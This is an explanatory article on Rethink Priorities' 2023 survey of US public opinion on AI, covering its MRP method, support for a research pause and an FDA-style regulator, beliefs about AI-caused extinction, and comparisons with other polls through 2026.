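# Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of US public opinion on AI risk

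## What was the survey, and how did it estimate the views of the whole country?

In April 2023 the American think tank Rethink Priorities ran an online poll about artificial intelligence (AI). Two of its researchers, Jamie Elsey and David Moss, published the results that May in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause in some kinds of AI research, that 70% wanted a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate AI, and that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years.

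Those percentages are estimates for all US adults. A statistical model produced them from the answers of 2,444 volunteers who had signed up to take surveys for money. The accuracy of the estimates depends a good deal on that model and on who the volunteers were.

### Why another poll

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) prompted the survey. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the letter on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but said they did not want to halt AI development in general.

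Within days, on 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause. The question repeated the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and included no argument against a pause. After comments in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, in which it changed the order of the questions and tested three wordings of the pause question. A majority supported a pause under each wording.

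Elsey and Moss set out to replicate this work "conceptually", which means asking about the same things in different words to see whether the answers hold up. They also borrowed from two earlier polls, one by Monmouth University in January 2023 and one by Harris and MITRE in November 2022. Their own poll covered seven subjects:

- a pause on certain kinds of AI research
- regulation of AI by a federal agency, on the model of the FDA
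- worry in daily life about AI's negative effects
- the likelihood that AI causes human extinction within 10 years, and within 50
- the likelihood that AI becomes more intelligent than people
- the most likely cause of human extinction, from a short list
- whether AI will do more good or more harm

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018, and by 2023 it worked on animal welfare, global health, AI governance and threats to humanity's long-term future. It paid for the April survey itself, though most of its money came from a few donors. It also had a team working on US regulation of AI, which critics could cite as evidence of an agenda.

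### Who answered

Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The invitation described "A survey about current attitudes" and did not mention AI, which was sensible because a title about AI would have drawn people who already cared about the subject. The survey was in English, took about five minutes and paid £0.75 (roughly $0.93). Rethink Priorities set no quotas, so the mix of sexes and ages in the sample could differ from that of the population.

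Of the 2,523 people who took part, 2,444 consented, finished and passed two attention checks. These checks, one near the start and one near the end, were questions that catch people who click without reading.

The published versions give different dates for the survey. The PDF gives 14 April throughout, while Rethink Priorities' Effective Altruism Forum post gives 14 April in its summary but 21 April in its appendix and in its passage on worry. The later date is probably a mistake, because Rethink Priorities placed the first poll in "mid April" when it compared the answers with those from its June follow-up. A week makes little difference to the results, although news about AI was moving fast that spring.

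### From volunteers to a national estimate

Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate the whole country's views from the volunteers' answers. Poststratification is the simpler of the two parts, and an invented example using only age can illustrate it.

| Age group | Share of sample | Share of population | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80% | 55% | 45% |
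| 50 and over | 20% | 45% | 60% |

The unweighted sample gives 0.80 × 45 + 0.20 × 60 = 48% support for a pause. That figure is too low because the sample has too few older people, who are more likely to support a pause. Using the population's age shares instead gives 0.55 × 45 + 0.45 × 60 = 51.75%, a majority. This adjustment makes each older respondent count for more without changing anyone's answer.

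With many traits at once, the method has too few respondents to work with. Six age brackets, five levels of education, two sexes, four racial groups, three party labels and 51 places to live (the states and the District of Columbia) would make 36,720 combinations, even without income. The survey had 2,444 respondents, so most combinations would contain nobody. The regression half of MRP deals with this, and the whole procedure goes roughly as follows.

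1. **Fit a model to the respondents.** The model predicts a person's answer from age, sex, race, education, household income, party, state and region, together with the state's Republican vote share in 2020. It also allows the effect of education to differ by age, and the effect of sex to differ by race. "Multilevel" means that groups lend each other information. If only a handful of people from Wyoming took part, the model does not take their answers at face value but pulls the estimate for Wyoming towards what similar people and places would suggest.
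2. **Count the population.** Elsey and Moss took the number of adults with each combination of traits from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. The Census Bureau does not record party, so they estimated how each combination divides between the parties with a second model, which they fitted to the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey.
3. **Predict an answer for every combination**, including those with no respondents.
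4. **Average the predictions**, weighting each by the number of people it stands for.

If combination *j* contains *N*ⱼ adults and the model predicts that a share *p*ⱼ of them support a pause, the national estimate is Σ*N*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σ*N*ⱼ. The model also gives a range of plausible values for each *p*ⱼ, and the survey's 95% intervals for the national estimates come from these ranges. The intervals differ from question to question, so the poll has no single margin of error.

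MRP has a respectable record. Elsey and Moss cite Wang and colleagues (2015), who used it to forecast elections from unrepresentative polls. Election forecasts can be checked against the result, but there was no vote on pausing AI in April 2023 to check the survey's estimates against.

### What "nationally representative" can mean

In a review of its work that summer, Rethink Priorities called the April survey "nationally-representative". The phrase has a fairly firm basis for a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random and knows each one's chance of selection. In an opt-in sample those chances are unknown, so the phrase can mean only that the estimates match the population on the traits in the model.

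The accuracy of this adjustment depends on whether people who joined Prolific think like people with the same combination of traits who did not. In the invented example, if 60% of older *Prolific users* favour a pause but 70% of older Americans do, true national support is 0.55 × 45 + 0.45 × 70 = 56.25%. Poststratification still gives 51.75%. A sample ten times the size would give the same wrong figure, with a narrower 95% interval around it.

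For this reason some pollsters object to these terms altogether. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body, that with volunteer panels "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided" and that a margin of sampling error is "misleading". AAPOR's 2020 code is more permissive and lets pollsters report a measure of precision for such samples if they describe the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. Elsey and Moss describe their model well. They list the variables and the sources of the population counts, and they state that no method can correct for every sampling bias. To validate their assumptions they offer one check, which concerns internet use.

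People who take online surveys may spend more time online than most. Elsey and Moss therefore asked respondents how often they used the internet, and recalculated the results with weights that also accounted for their answers. They could not include internet use in the MRP model, presumably because the census table does not include it. The new weights barely changed the estimates. Where frequent and infrequent users differed, the infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI.

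The check cannot cover people who are never online, since none of them took part. Elsey and Moss put them at about 7% of adults, based on a 2021 estimate by the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, and argued that such a small group could not change the results much. The arithmetic supports this. If 51% is right for the other 93% of adults, national support for a pause would be 47% if no offline people supported it and 54% if all of them did, and both extremes are very unlikely. A more serious gap is that some people who are online all day never think of joining Prolific, and weighting Prolific users by their internet habits does not show how those people differ from them.

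### How far off are opt-in samples?

In 2024 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and animals, gave its survey to both Prolific users and a sample from the polling firm Ipsos that closely matched the census. The Prolific users were more educated and more liberal, and had more experience with AI. They also saw lower risks from AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, which describes the comparison, reports that 14% of the Prolific sample were agnostics, against 5% of the Ipsos sample. Elsey and Moss's model includes education and party, but not religion or experience with AI.

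If the same gap existed in April 2023, the April survey understated how risky Americans thought AI was. But the comparison came a year later and used different questions, and the Ipsos respondents may not have had typical opinions even though they matched the census. In its second April poll, YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them, so a sample with too many AI users might instead overstate concern. It is hard to tell which way the survey was biased, if it was biased at all.

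Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) gives the most useful figures for the likely size of the error in an opt-in sample. In 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, nearly 30,000 people in all, and compared the answers with 28 facts known from government data, such as rates of smoking and voting. After identical weighting, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who say yes to nearly everything. However, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came much closer.

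Pew's 5.8 points can't be taken as the error of a Prolific poll about AI opinions, because Pew tested facts and did not name its suppliers. Panels also vary a lot. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a 2026 journal article covering 13,053 respondents, found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population better, on other measures as well as demographics, but often contained less careful respondents. Two attention checks early in a survey improved the quality of the answers without making the sample less representative. The April survey had no quotas and two attention checks, only one of which came early. *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities' survey series from 2024 onwards, combines quotas with MRP.

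Pollsters still disagree about how much random sampling matters. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both probability and nonprobability surveys, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, accept that probability panels have low response rates but hold that nonprobability samples often give worse estimates. AI-generated answers are a newer problem for volunteer panels. Langer cites two 2026 studies that found signs of them in about 4% and 6% of Prolific responses. Those figures are weak evidence about responses in April 2023, but they matter to anyone who repeats the poll on Prolific today.

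Other polls from the same month offer only limited reassurance, because YouGov's respondents were volunteers too. YouGov corrects for this differently, by choosing people from its panel to match a random sample of census respondents. But if people who join survey panels share an outlook that demographics don't capture, YouGov and Rethink Priorities could agree and both be wrong.

Much of the April survey would hold up even with an error of the size Pew found. If support for a pause were six points lower and opposition six points higher, supporters would still lead by 45% to 31%. But if the survey overstated support by little more than one point, it would be wrong to say that *most* Americans supported a pause.

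## How much support did it find for a pause and for regulation?

Elsey and Moss estimate that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Regulation was more popular, with 70% in favour of a federal agency and 21% against. Some pollsters who asked similar questions in 2023 got figures almost 20 percentage points higher or lower.

### Support for a pause

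The April survey's pause question told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, then briefly gave an opposing view from "other technology leaders". Elsey and Moss included both sides because they wanted to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants.

Women were more supportive of a pause than men, and men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose one. The oldest respondents were the most supportive age group. Party made no clear difference, and supporters outnumbered opponents in every group Elsey and Moss looked at.

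YouGov had found much stronger support on 3 April, with 69% in favour of a pause and 13% against. That question presented only the letter's argument and mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it. In its second poll, YouGov randomly assigned the 1,000 respondents to one of three wordings. One asked only about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and another kept the original wording. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

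| Poll (April 2023) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | For a pause | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | For a pause | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | For and against | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| April survey | For and against | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

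Support for a pause under the original wording fell eight points between YouGov's two polls, so something other than the wording must have changed. The second poll asked about a pause after a series of questions on human extinction, surveyed only citizens, and took place when the letter was no longer recent news.

### Did neutral wording lower the figure?

Elsey and Moss suggest that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may explain why they found less support than YouGov. YouGov's experiment provides little evidence for this explanation. Adding the critics' arguments to the original question lowered support by one point, and this balanced version still got slightly more support than the version with no arguments. Only about 333 people saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a five-point effect, but the gap between YouGov's balanced version and the April survey is nine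 points.

Another possible cause is that the April survey offered a neutral answer, while YouGov's published results show none. Someone who leans slightly towards a pause may choose the midpoint if there is one, but choose "somewhat support" if the alternatives are opposing it or being unsure.

The neutral option probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. It should draw people away from both sides, yet opposition was higher in the April survey than in any of YouGov's versions. If it had drawn away supporters and opponents in equal proportion, support among people who took a side would have stayed the same, but it was 67% in the April survey and between 72% and 76% in YouGov's second poll.

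YouGov's first poll suggests that a neutral option would appeal more to opponents of a pause than to supporters, which counts against it as the explanation. About two-fifths of supporters in that poll supported a pause only "somewhat", while more than two-thirds of opponents opposed it only "somewhat". If people with weaker views are the most likely to choose a midpoint, the neutral option should have reduced opposition more than support.

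Chance could explain the difference between 67% and 72%, but it is unlikely to explain the difference from all three YouGov versions together. The remaining explanations are the samples and the finer details of wording. If Prolific users see less risk in AI than other Americans do, they may have been less supportive of a pause. The opposing view may also have been more persuasive coming from "other technology leaders" than from YouGov's unnamed critics. Neither organisation tried several wordings and response scales on the same sample, which could have separated these explanations.

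Later polls in 2023 had similar results. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024, includes a YouGov poll from June 2023 in which 56% supported a six-month pause and 20% opposed it. In July, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, found that 49% of voters supported and 25% opposed "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", almost the same as in the April survey.

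An outright ban was much less popular than a pause. When the polling firm Public First asked about "banning new research into AI" in March 2023, 24% thought it was a good idea and 48% a bad one. The 51% support for a pause in April therefore doesn't imply the same support for stopping AI research permanently.

### A regulator like the FDA

The regulation question gave no arguments for or against regulation. AI Impacts records it as "Do you think AI should be regulated by a federal agency", with "similarly to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices" in brackets. Taken literally, the comparison implies a strict system, since a company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug. The survey did not check whether respondents had approval before release in mind or only wanted some government oversight.

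Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) had asked a nearly identical question in January and found only 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Interviewers surveyed a probability sample of 805 adults by landline and mobile phone. The margin of error was 5.7 points, so sampling error alone would not raise Monmouth's 55% to 70%.

Several other pollsters asked about an AI regulator in 2023. The table uses the figures that AI Impacts collected, and its last column again leaves out people who did not take a side.

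| Poll (2023) | What respondents judged | For | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | A federal agency regulating the use of AI, as the FDA does drugs | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March | Creating a new agency, similar to the FDA, for new AI models | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March (likely voters) | Creating a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI | 62% | 27% | 70% |
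| April survey | Regulation by a federal agency, as the FDA does drugs | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| Ipsos, April | Establishing an oversight body dedicated to AI | 69% | 18% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, July (voters) | A federal agency regulating the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 80% |

Public First found the lowest support, at 50%, but more than a quarter of its respondents took neither side. The 41% opposition in Monmouth's poll is unusual, and its cause is hard to identify because Monmouth's poll differs from the April survey in several ways.

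Monmouth's poll came before the release of GPT-4 and the open letter. The figures in the last column of the table rise with each later poll, as one would expect if concern was growing, but they do not establish a trend because the wording changed each time and two of the polls covered only voters.

Volunteers for online surveys may favour regulation more than people who answer the phone. Prolific users lean liberal, which would raise support, but they also perceive less risk, which would lower it. Adjusting for party may not remove the effect of their liberal leanings, since they can be more liberal than other people in the same party.

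Monmouth's telephone interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer, and only 4% of respondents volunteered it, compared with 9% in the April survey. This may have pushed some undecided people into opposition. However, telephone respondents are not always sceptical. In a Fox News telephone poll of registered voters in late April 2023, 76% said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI.

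Monmouth's wording, which asked whether people would "favor or oppose" an agency, reminds them that opposing it is a reasonable answer. The April survey asked a yes-or-no question, and some people tend to say yes to those whatever the subject. Some respondents may also have skimmed over the comparison with the FDA, which was in brackets, and answered the broader question of whether AI should be regulated. In the Harris and MITRE poll of November 2022, 82% agreed that it should be.

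Timing and wording seem the most likely causes, but the evidence doesn't rule out the others. Most of these polls found majority support for federal regulation, and supporters outnumbered opponents in all of them. The 70% figure is less certain, and people who quote it should quote the question too.

### Why did party matter for regulation but not for a pause?

Women supported both regulation and a pause more than men did. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans and independents did, although support was sizeable in every group. The party gap was very wide in Monmouth's poll, with 70% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 36% of Republicans in favour.

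Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons why no such gap appeared for the pause. Respondents may have imagined AI companies pausing voluntarily, as the open letter first asked, without government interference, or some may have disliked the FDA as a model but not regulation in general. Both explanations fit the usual Republican suspicion of federal agencies. The survey did not test either one, because it neither asked who should enforce a pause nor offered a different kind of regulator.

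A later poll fits rather poorly with the first explanation, that government involvement put Republicans off. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would impose a pause by law. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it. If the explanation were right, the gap would probably be wider. But the bill also included a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and three years of news may have changed people's views, so the poll is only weak evidence about opinion in April 2023.

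### Which attitudes went with support?

For each policy, Elsey and Moss also fitted a regression that predicted support from people's other attitudes to AI and from their age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. To see how much one attitude mattered, they varied it in the model while holding the other attitudes at the sample's median answer.

People were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to do more harm than good, worried about it in daily life, or thought it might cause extinction within 50 years. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, and were also more likely to oppose regulation. People who worried about AI or thought it might cause extinction were more likely to support regulation, but Elsey and Moss did not find those associations robust.

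The regressions can't show that persuading people of the danger would make them support a pause. Everyone answered all the questions in a single sitting, so the data can't establish which attitude came first. A person who already dislikes AI companies might for that reason both support a pause and rate the risks as high. Controlling for age or party does not account for a general distrust of technology, which the survey did not measure.

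Older people were the most supportive of a pause, and women were more supportive than men, but probably not because they believed more strongly in superintelligence or extinction. Belief that AI might cause extinction fell with age, and women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping in later polls

By 2025 pollsters were asking about more powerful systems and attaching conditions to the pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) covers a survey of 1,509 adults that summer. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. It gave no opposing view. Of the respondents, 67% favoured the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

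That autumn the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. In it, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On a separate question, which is easy to confuse with the first, 64% also thought that *superhuman* AI should wait for proof of safety and control or never be built.

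The survey's design probably encouraged caution. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against developing them. One reason against was human extinction. If the questionnaire followed the order of the report, they did this before the question about a pause.

Respondents could also support several approaches at once. Since 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, though heavy regulation was the most popular approach in that group. People who supported a policy therefore found it acceptable but didn't necessarily prefer it to the alternatives.

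Polls that make people choose between pausing and continuing AI development find less support for a pause. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the same week that leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. Support now differed by party. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% chose a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue.

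Support for halting development drops further when slowing down is also an option. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what AI companies should do. 47% of adults chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, which is close to what other pollsters call a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause in a support-or-oppose question might well accept something milder.

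| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% for |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 (likely voters) | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
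| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

These pollsters all asked different questions, so comparing the figures in this table with each other, or with the 51% from April 2023, doesn't show whether support rose or fell. Data for Progress combined two policies, so its 68% doesn't measure support for a pause alone.

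Other polls ask about the pace of AI development, but views on pace don't necessarily imply support for a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in September 2026, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The poll has the advantage of a probability sample of 2,140 people. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

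Later polls find near-unanimous support for regulating AI but much less agreement about who should set the rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though it used an agree-or-disagree format that tends to inflate support. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the US government should write them for private companies, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set.

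The Future of Life Institute's item on regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment, is probably the closest match to the April survey's regulation question. Close to three-quarters of respondents supported it, near the 70% support in April 2023, but they had first read about expert-level and superhuman AI, and the item did not mention a federal agency. Public confidence in such an agency may be weaker than support for regulation itself. A Fox News poll found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, but it also found little confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

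## How many people thought AI might cause human extinction?

Most Americans did not expect AI to wipe out humanity within 50 years. Elsey and Moss estimate that 22% of US adults thought this was at least moderately likely, and 9% thought it was at least moderately likely within 10 years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely".

Even fewer people, 4%, picked AI when asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change (27%), an asteroid impact (9%) and a pandemic (8%).

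The 4% figure depends heavily on the format of the question. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 50% of people agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, according to AI Impacts' collection of polls. The true figure is unlikely to have fallen from 50% to 4% while AI was improving so quickly. It is easy to agree with a statement, but anyone who chose AI from the list of possible causes of extinction in April 2023 had to choose it over nuclear war.

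### Why was YouGov's figure twice as high?

In its second April poll, YouGov found that 44% of adult citizens thought AI was likely to end the human race, including 17% who said "very likely" and 27% who said "somewhat likely". Elsey and Moss point out that YouGov set no time limit. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction in the year 3000 could truthfully answer "very likely" to YouGov and "not at all likely" to both questions in Rethink Priorities' April survey.

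YouGov's own results suggest that people's answers depend heavily on the time limit. YouGov also asked about extinction from any cause, and 18% thought this at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 51% within a thousand years.

The answer options differed too. The April survey offered "only slightly likely", which suits a person who puts the risk at a few per cent. In YouGov's poll, the same person might have chosen "somewhat likely" and been counted in the 44%. Nobody tested the two scales with the same time limit, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

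Another widely reported figure, 46%, measures concern. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss object that respondents could interpret the question as asking how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. For example, a parent can be very concerned about the possibility of a child drowning without thinking it likely.

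The effect of age varies between polls. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth University Polling Institute found the reverse in a telephone poll that January, where 46% of adults under 35 were worried about a threat to human existence, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Like YouGov's poll, the April survey found more concern among younger adults, but both relied on online volunteers, and young people who join survey panels may not be typical of their age group.

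### Did respondents hide their views?

People might understate their fear of AI to avoid seeming unhinged, or overstate it to avoid seeming naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of the population they thought would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. Someone who is embarrassed to admit a belief may still report honestly that other people hold it.

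Respondents guessed in percentage bands, and 64% guessed between 0% and 20%. Elsey and Moss fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to turn the bands into exact percentages. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both above the 9% of respondents who expressed the belief themselves.

The gap may mean that some people kept quiet about their fears, but Elsey and Moss say they can't tell from their data, because respondents may instead have overestimated how worried others were or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. Careless guessing would also raise the average, because if the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high. The median is less sensitive to extreme guesses, and it is only four points above 9%, less than the width of one answer band.

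The method also assumes that people know something about what others privately think. If everyone hid their fears, respondents would have little besides their own fears to base their answers on.

### What did people say when asked for a percentage?

In a second survey in June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

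All four figures can describe the same set of answers. Here is an invented example with 100 people:

| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 15% | 10 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 80% | 15 |

The most common answer was 1%, and the median was 15%. The mean was 25.6%, and 12 of those percentage points came from the 15 of the 100 people who answered 80%. If they had answered 40% instead, the mean would have been 19.6% and the median would not have changed.

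The headline "Americans put the risk at 26%" would mislead readers, because most Americans gave a lower number. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution.

Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not grasp what their percentages imply. According to its June write-up, 66% of the public answered "not at all likely" in April, probably to the 10-year question. Only 13% chose zero in June. The longer period in the June question must account for some of the difference, but many people probably also use "not at all likely" for a risk of about 1%.

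Public First got a very different result in March 2023. It asked about the risk that an advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. That period extends past 2100, which should have raised the figure. A more likely explanation is that Public First offered six fixed options, of which 1% was the third lowest. People who have never considered the question may take the middle of the list as a hint about what answer is sensible. When people can name any percentage, some may write 50% to mean that they have no idea.

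### Could the typical belief really be 15%?

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) makes the main argument against the 15% median. It argues that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower, because people see several other risks as bigger.

Suppose that someone gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and thinks that nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic are each at least as likely to do so. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if each possible extinction has one cause, the chances add up:

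5 × 15% = 75%

This person would have to believe that humanity has at most a one-in-four chance of reaching 2100. More generously, each 15% could be read as the chance that a threat would end humanity if nothing else did so first. If the threats are independent, the total chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. That view is still very bleak and probably rare, since only about half of YouGov's respondents thought extinction even somewhat likely within a thousand years.

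The argument's weak point is its assumption that people rank all four other threats above AI. The April survey doesn't show this, because respondents could choose only one cause. A person who picked nuclear war showed only that they thought it at least as likely as AI to cause extinction, which takes the total to 30%. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rethink Priorities noted that AI could have been many people's second choice.

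YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 adult citizens in August and let them choose up to three causes. Of the respondents, 16% included AI, four times the share in the April 2023 survey. Besides the extra choices, two more years of AI progress and a longer list of causes may have affected the result. AI still ranked behind the same four threats, with nuclear war at 55% and asteroids at 22%.

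Polls in which people rated each threat separately better support AI Impacts. Public First asked about seven dangers in March 2023, and AI came last, with 28% seeing a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilisation. In YouGov's second April poll, AI came seventh out of nine for likelihood. But these results are for the whole public, and a threat can rank low overall even if a sizeable minority puts it near the top.

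AI Impacts also assumes that people's probabilities are consistent with each other, which they often aren't. YouGov found that 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone in the second group should also be in the first. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one that includes it. Someone who makes this mistake could put the risk of extinction at 15% from AI, 20% from nuclear war, and only 10% from all causes combined.

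Some respondents may have had no real estimate for a pollster to discover. Elsey and Moss cautioned that their April questions might draw out pseudo-opinions, which people make up on the spot when asked, and mentioned that a qualitative project on how people think about these questions was already under way. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) issued a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* later sorted people's comments into themes, which gave some insight into their reasoning. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other priorities were more important.

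The wording of the statement may have prompted that comparison. But Public First's respondents gave a similar reason. Of those who put the risk from AI below 1%, 53% said something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. Many people therefore seem to have had a rough sense that AI was a lesser threat, without having a number in mind. AI Impacts is probably right that 15% is too high an estimate of what the typical person believed, but its argument doesn't provide a better one.

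### Why did people who expected superhuman AI worry so little?

Elsey and Moss estimate that 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Yet in their daily lives, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

"Eventually" in the extinction question could mean in several centuries, whereas the worry question was about how often people have AI on their minds now. Most people who think nuclear war could end humanity presumably don't worry about it for much of the day either. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that they had no figures on how much people worry about other issues, so it is hard to say whether 72% is unusually high.

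Respondents may also have set a low bar for calling AI "more intelligent" than people. Even in April 2023, one in ten said that it already was, and some of them may have been thinking of chess or arithmetic. AI Impacts suggests that surveys on AI may get a lot of noise from people who will agree to almost anything. This is also a reason not to read much into the 4% who chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

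In Elsey and Moss's regressions, the strongest predictor of worry about AI was expecting it to do more harm than good, followed by belief in extinction within 50 years, and then by belief in superhuman AI. They suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may think about it more because they can do something about it. Alternatively, answers to the question about good and harm may have reflected every kind of concern about AI, including extinction.

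### Did Americans expect more good than harm?

In the April survey, 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected equal amounts of each. Respondents to Monmouth's January poll were far more pessimistic, with 9% expecting more good, 41% more harm, and 46% equal amounts. Elsey and Moss call this the largest difference between their results and earlier polls, and say the cause is unclear.

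Monmouth offered three answers, while Elsey and Moss let people say how much more good or harm they expected. Someone who leans slightly towards optimism might choose "about equal" from Monmouth's list but a mildly positive answer from the longer list. This difference in options can't explain the whole gap, because the middle answer was 27 points less popular in the April survey, and even if all 27 points had moved to the optimists, Monmouth's 9% would have become only 36%.

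A change in public opinion is also an unlikely explanation. When Monmouth asked the same question in 2015, 11% expected more good than harm. That share barely moved in eight years, so it probably did not grow fivefold in under three months, even though GPT-4 was released in that time.

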